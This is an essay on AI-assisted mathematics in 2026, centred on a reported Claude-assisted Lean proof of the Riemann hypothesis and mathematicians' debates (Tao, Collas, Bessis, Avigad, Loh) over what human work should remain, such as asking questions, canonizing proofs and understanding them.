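On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had chosen the problem for personal reasons, calling it "the sacred object in mathematics for me since my childhood," according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. He used an internal version of Claude, presumably available to him because he worked at Anthropic. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*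 that Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

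The formal proof has about 17 million lines. On November 21, two organizations that support Lean and Mathlib jointly certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland verified it on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same. Alpöge also claims a more general result, which the reported certification does not cover. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize.

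The six decisions fell as follows in four of these cases:

| Decision | Minimo | FERMAT | Zeta zeros, August 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The program, from axioms people supplied | The program, using rules people wrote | Sumner set the hypothesis; Claude found a result on a related question | Alpöge |
| Writing its formal statement | The program | The program | Claude and a staff member | People, in Mathlib |
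| Choosing intermediate statements | The program | The automated prover | Claude | Alpöge and Claude |
| Ordering the work | People set a fixed budget; the program searched within it | A scoring program that an AI wrote | Sumner told Claude to continue; Claude divided the work | Alpöge chose the approach; Claude took over parts of it |
| Proving | The program | The automated prover | Claude | Alpöge and Claude |
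| Accepting the result | A proof checker | The automated prover | Comparator, company mathematicians and two outside experts | Lean, other checkers and outside mathematicians |

In November, people controlled the question and its formal statement about as fully as anyone could, but they have much less grasp of the answer. Alpöge released only the Lean code, and in a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times, he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge has already named the extended Riemann hypothesis as a target and expects the method to reach it with more time.

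## What mathematicians say people should keep

By the time Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians had spent months arguing about what people should still do once AI can prove hard theorems. Most of those discussed below accept that AI will do much of the proving, but they disagree about why people should keep the rest and how much of it they can keep.

### Tao's "Math 2.0"

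Tao gave a public lecture called "Math 2.0" at Caltech on October 9. He had planned to speak on "Machine Assisted Proof" but changed much of the content because of recent events. He described a historical "Math 1.0", then a present state caused by too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems (*Math 2.0*, 2026). In the "Math 2.0" he hopes for, AI would help sustain the community of mathematicians and the role of mathematical understanding in guiding applications.

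Tao's August essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), is based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe it, that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and then to consider what mathematicians want. His partial list includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training successors and making things of lasting beauty.

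These goals used to advance together. Someone working on a hard problem might invent a technique, others would learn it, and it would eventually reach textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals. Tao expects this measure to fail under heavy optimization, as Goodhart's law predicts, and gives two reasons why AI makes that likely. Generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also earn money from achievements that are easy to quote and benchmark.

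A proof checker removes some of that gap, since a proof can't merely look correct to Lean's kernel. But it leaves the gap between a correct proof and one that helps anybody. Tao shows this by starting from the goal "solve as many problems as possible" and repairing it each time it proves inadequate. He ends with five stages:

1. Someone or something generates a proof.
2. People or software verify it.
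3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result enters the standard theory, in its natural generality and with the right proof in place of the first one. Tao calls this canonicalization.

AI has sped up the first two stages, so he expects proofs to pile up before the later ones. Software can help journals filter submissions, but he doubts it can replace human referees. He considers canonicalization the slowest stage, the hardest for AI to optimize, and the most valuable. AI companies depend on it too, because their models learned from theories that mathematicians had already reworked this way.

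Tao made a similar case at Harvard, according to CafeF's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, a Vietnamese article based on a Business Insider report. He wants AI to handle heavy calculation and the technical search for solutions, while people concentrate on asking new research questions, explaining theorems intuitively, and directing how the computer tools work together. In March, OpenAI (2026) summarized his view similarly on its forum, listing the scarce skills as choosing the right problem, designing the workflow, and checking the result.

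He would also change what mathematicians reward and how they train. At a Stanford symposium in the spring, he proposed judging a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* (Bumiller), he and other mathematicians call for more human-centered training and stronger oral defenses. Talks and oral defenses both test understanding, since a speaker who has only a verified file will struggle with unexpected questions.

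Terence Tao suggests building separate infrastructure for machine proofs, The Decoder reports in *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He compares AI to cars, which clogged streets made for pedestrians and then changed cities in ways few people had planned. Mathematicians could set up libraries of rough machine proofs for people to refine, instead of training AI to write papers for ordinary journals.

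The best reply to Tao is that AI may also learn to do the tasks he lists as human. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, ended his own lecture at the July congress by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he expected it to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Expert opinion about what AI can do has also become outdated quickly. In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By the following August, he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

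This reply does not refute Tao's main point. If the number of solved problems no longer reflects what mathematicians care about, it is a bad target whether people or machines pose the problems. But Tao then needs a reason for people to keep asking the questions besides the fact that they are better at it for now.

### Understanding as the product

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematics. He considers the product to be human understanding, which each reader has to rebuild. In his view, producing theorems and rebuilding the understanding behind them form a loop. He worries that AI will speed up the production of theorems while nobody pays for the rebuilding.

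Collas applies this to ten solutions to long-open problems that OpenAI announced in August. Each cost roughly $2,000, not counting failed attempts or the cost of developing the model. OpenAI supplied Lean certificates and manuscripts prepared with human help, but the manuscripts name none of the people who helped, so a reader who gets stuck has no author to write to. Collas accepts that the proofs may be perfectly correct, but he objects that OpenAI left other people to place them in context, repair them, teach them and make them usable in further work, which can take years.

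Collas also argues that half of mathematics consists of deciding which definitions are worth making. He wrote in August that no system yet did this. AI agents had written definitions by then, but mostly to finish a particular proof, which is a much easier test than founding a subject. He says he wouldn't bet against machines learning to do it with greater scale. Even if they did, he argues, someone would still have to recognize a good choice as good.

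*From Solvers to Research* describes an experiment, suggested by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, that would come close to testing this. It would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture but no outside data or theory. The conjecture limits the size of the coefficients in a certain series. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on a large body of geometry that mathematicians had developed for other reasons. Without that theory, a prover might have to invent comparably powerful ideas or find a proof that doesn't need them.

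David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, is more concerned with how the profession rewards its members. *The fall of the theorem economy* begins with what he considers his best theorem, which he never wrote down beyond an informal remark at the bottom of his last slide at a conference. He understood the result, but a profession that counts published theorems would give him little credit for it.

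On his account, the profession rewards people mainly for proving theorems, so making proofs easy to produce could ruin mathematicians' careers while leaving most of what they value untouched. AI can't supply the change in how a person sees the subject, because nobody gets that by copying a result. He connects this with Kontorovich's idea of canonization, which is close to Tao's last stage. Mathematicians canonize a proof by finding concepts that make each step look almost obvious and by fitting the result into the rest of the subject. A huge formal proof that nobody can follow still needs to be canonized.

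But a true statement can be useful long before this happens, because an engineer or another mathematician may need only the conclusion. Some theorems may also have no conceptual proof to find. The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors, and its known proofs rely on a computer to check a large number of cases. Bessis accepts that there is some value in knowing a result without understanding it, but thinks mathematicians should usually treat this as an intermediate stage. The Fermat run supports his view on practical grounds, since its restricted versions of classical theorems can't replace the general ones.

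Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given proofs of open problems. This would reward some of the work that Collas and Bessis describe. But people would then start optimizing explanations too, and Tao already warns that AI can polish them too much. In a human proof, readers can tell from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where the author struggled. A machine may present the routine and difficult steps equally smoothly, which makes the text hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

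### Avigad and Loh on who stays in charge

Most of Avigad's March essay, best known for its account of the sphere-packing dispute, is about what mathematicians should do next. He thinks AI will soon prove theorems better than people can, and he offers his colleagues little comfort. Professional chess has survived strong chess programs, but schools don't require children to play chess for twelve years, as they do with mathematics. Mathematics departments also depend on teaching engineers and other students, who can already have AI do their homework. If the best argument for teaching mathematics is that people enjoy it, he expects the subject to struggle for support, as music and art do.

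He argues that people should stay involved in mathematics because it helps them use AI without surrendering their decisions to it. Mathematics lets them ask precise questions and demand answers they can check for themselves. He wants mathematicians to "own" the technology by deploying it and shaping it for their purposes, rather than only writing benchmarks for AI companies.

Collas raises the most serious objection, that the means of production now belong to someone else. No university can match the companies' computing power or staff. University mathematicians can still afford to direct large projects, as the Peking University team did, but that team relied on commercial models whose owners decide who gets access and when. Collas also points out that mathematicians can still check a finished proof without anyone's permission. They therefore have more control over accepting results than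 over producing them.

Avigad's colleagues, and perhaps Avigad himself, have since become more hopeful. In August he wrote that the people he talks to worry less about jobs than about how doing mathematics will feel (Avigad, 2026, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*). By October he found mathematicians' responses on blogs generally positive and encouraging, which surprised the people he met at a gathering of technology startups (Avigad, 2026, *The Future of Mathematics*).

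In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026), Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician known for his work in education, starts from the axiom "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." He observes that no intelligent species has handed control of its future to a much less capable one. If AI becomes much more capable than people, people shouldn't expect it to leave the decisions to them. Loh concludes that an industry committed to the axiom will need more and more people as AI advances, eventually more than exist, and that the shortage will force AI to slow down.

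The observation is a reasonable warning, but it rests on very few cases, and people design AI systems in a way that no species has designed another. The prediction about jobs is much weaker because it depends on industries keeping their commitment even when working without people would be cheaper, and an industry that competes on speed has a strong reason to break it. Loh's argument also applies to every occupation. It supports having people who understand the mathematics behind important decisions, but far fewer people might be needed for that than now do research.

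### The declarations and the Royal Society meeting

Mathematicians also made collective appeals. Loh lists three that quickly won wide support among them, with the number of signatures each had by September 19:

- The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics had more than 4,000. It is partly a code of conduct. Its seventh recommendation makes mathematicians responsible for supporting serious science journalism and explaining AI-assisted results to the public, and Collas credits OpenAI with following it by not claiming human authorship of its ten solutions.
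- The Math and AI statement had more than 7,000. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites it as "A severe misalignment of AI in mathematics", so its complaint is that AI companies' aims and mathematicians' aims have come apart.
- An open letter opposing the Caltech Mathathon had more than 2,000.

Many people may have signed more than one, so the totals can't be added. They are evidence that the concern is widespread in the profession, not that it is right. Loh reports that the economist Joshua Gans saw in the protests "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field." Another economist, Tyler Cowen, rejected the most cynical readings but also disagreed with the mathematicians. Loh thinks such objections work against an appeal that seems to protect only mathematicians, and he wants future declarations to begin with the benefit to everyone. For that reason, he preferred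 a September letter by Fellows of the Royal Society on existential risk from AI.

Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened a meeting at the Royal Society in late October for mathematicians to discuss how to respond to AI. The lecture hall was full and more than 750 people watched online. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

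The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report the same month, with priorities that include education, independent verification and access to AI. According to its summary, which Tao quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions, supplying key ideas, assessing the reliability of AI's results, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use. These tasks go well beyond stating a theorem and leaving the rest to a prover. At the Stanford symposium, Lean's creator, de Moura, put more emphasis on the statement. He told mathematicians that checking whether statements and definitions match a paper's intended meaning is "still going to be a human activity."

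### Human purposes and machine predictions

Many of these positions rest on the argument that a theorem matters because it helps people understand something or do something they care about. On this view, people set the standard of importance, so they should judge which questions are worth answering.

Gangloff's results on Mathlib suggest that machines can learn to predict mathematicians' taste well enough to be useful, but not yet well enough to replace it.

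The argument's premise would hold even if programs got better at predicting mathematicians' preferences. A good poll may predict an election, but the voters still decide who wins. If mathematicians came to care about something new, a program that had learned their old preferences would no longer predict their judgments correctly. But the premise doesn't show that people must make every judgment themselves. They could let a program rank a million conjectures, check a sample, and change the standard when they dislike the result.

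Collas has a further objection to trained rankers. Mathematicians value a notion for what they can eventually build on it, which nobody knows when they first rank it. For example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of degree five, and Évariste Galois developed a framework that explains which equations have such formulas. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. The Paris Academy rejected Galois's memoir in 1831, so a program trained to predict the Academy's verdicts would presumably have rejected it too.

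But human experts made that mistake, so Collas's objection is a reason to distrust any early ranking, whether by people or machines, and to let more than one judge decide what receives attention. People, unlike a ranker, can make a notion succeed by taking it up and building on it. They lose some of that ability if a few companies' systems determine which results anyone sees.

### Learning to ask by proving

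A second argument is that mathematicians learn which questions are good by trying to prove things, failing, and noticing what got in the way. If they hand proving over to machines, the next generation may still have the job of choosing questions but not learn how to do it.

Tao says that people working slowly toward a proof also develop expertise, map the surrounding area, record instructive dead ends and find new directions for research. AI can go straight from hypothesis to result without producing any of these benefits, according to The Decoder. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at Stanford that people might outsource thinking within a few years, but "you have to do the understanding for yourself."

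The evidence that people learn to pose good questions by proving theorems comes mostly from mathematicians' experience. The questions in First Proof's first round came up during the contributors' own research, which fits the argument. But nearly everyone who now poses good research questions learned by proving theorems, because there was hardly any other way to learn, so we can't tell from their success whether another kind of training would work as well. A direct test would be to teach one group of students to prove results themselves and another to direct AI provers, then have experts judge each group's questions without knowing who asked them.

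Tao's own history suggests that the effort to understand a proof may matter more than producing one. His August essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was much younger. He struggled through such papers until he understood how Bourgain thought, and later sought them out. Since Tao learned this from someone else's proofs, students might learn in a similar way from machine proofs, if they have a reason to work through them and if the proofs contain a way of thinking to discover.

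*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* makes a more optimistic comparison. It suggests that automating parts of proof would bring mathematicians closer to other scientists, who look for ideas while machines do more of the technical work. Scientists do keep asking good questions after delegating much of their work, but they also spend years learning what their instruments can get wrong. The comparison therefore supports handing over some of the proving more than it supports skipping the training.

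Matthew Colbrook of Cambridge has started AIM, a collection of open problems in applied mathematics that treats asking questions as something to practice directly. Each problem comes with a precise statement, motivation and references. In *AIM* (Colbrook, 2026), he invites students and early-career researchers to shape the field by asking good questions as well as by working on the problems. The project began in October, so there has been little time to see whether it trains anyone.

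### Proofs that nobody has read

The last argument applies even to experts who already know how to ask good questions. Reading a proof often gives them ideas about what to try next, because they can see which assumptions the result depends on and where the method might extend. If nobody reads the proof, people may be unable to choose the next question sensibly.

Unread proofs exist. Tao wrote in August that the Erdős problems site and others like it held dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to judge what they had submitted. He also warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon appear that no human understood well enough to explain. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later seems to fit that description.

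Even so, Alpöge easily named his next target, so the strong form of the argument is wrong. People can choose famous questions without understanding the latest proof, because earlier mathematicians left plenty of them. But they would miss questions that people notice only by understanding a proof, such as the more general theorem suggested by the factorization of n³ − n.

People have also read some AI proofs and learned from them. The proof of Erdős problem 728 soon led to further work by Pomerance and Sothanaphan. In October, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* listed an article about an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis and keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had worked through that proof, unlike other recent ones, and one mathematician called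 the implications "staggering."

These examples show that a machine's proof can lead people to new questions, but they involve results that experts thought worth their time. When hundreds of manuscripts arrive in a single release, mathematicians have to choose which proofs to read before they know what is in them, and the proofs nobody reads won't lead anyone to new questions.
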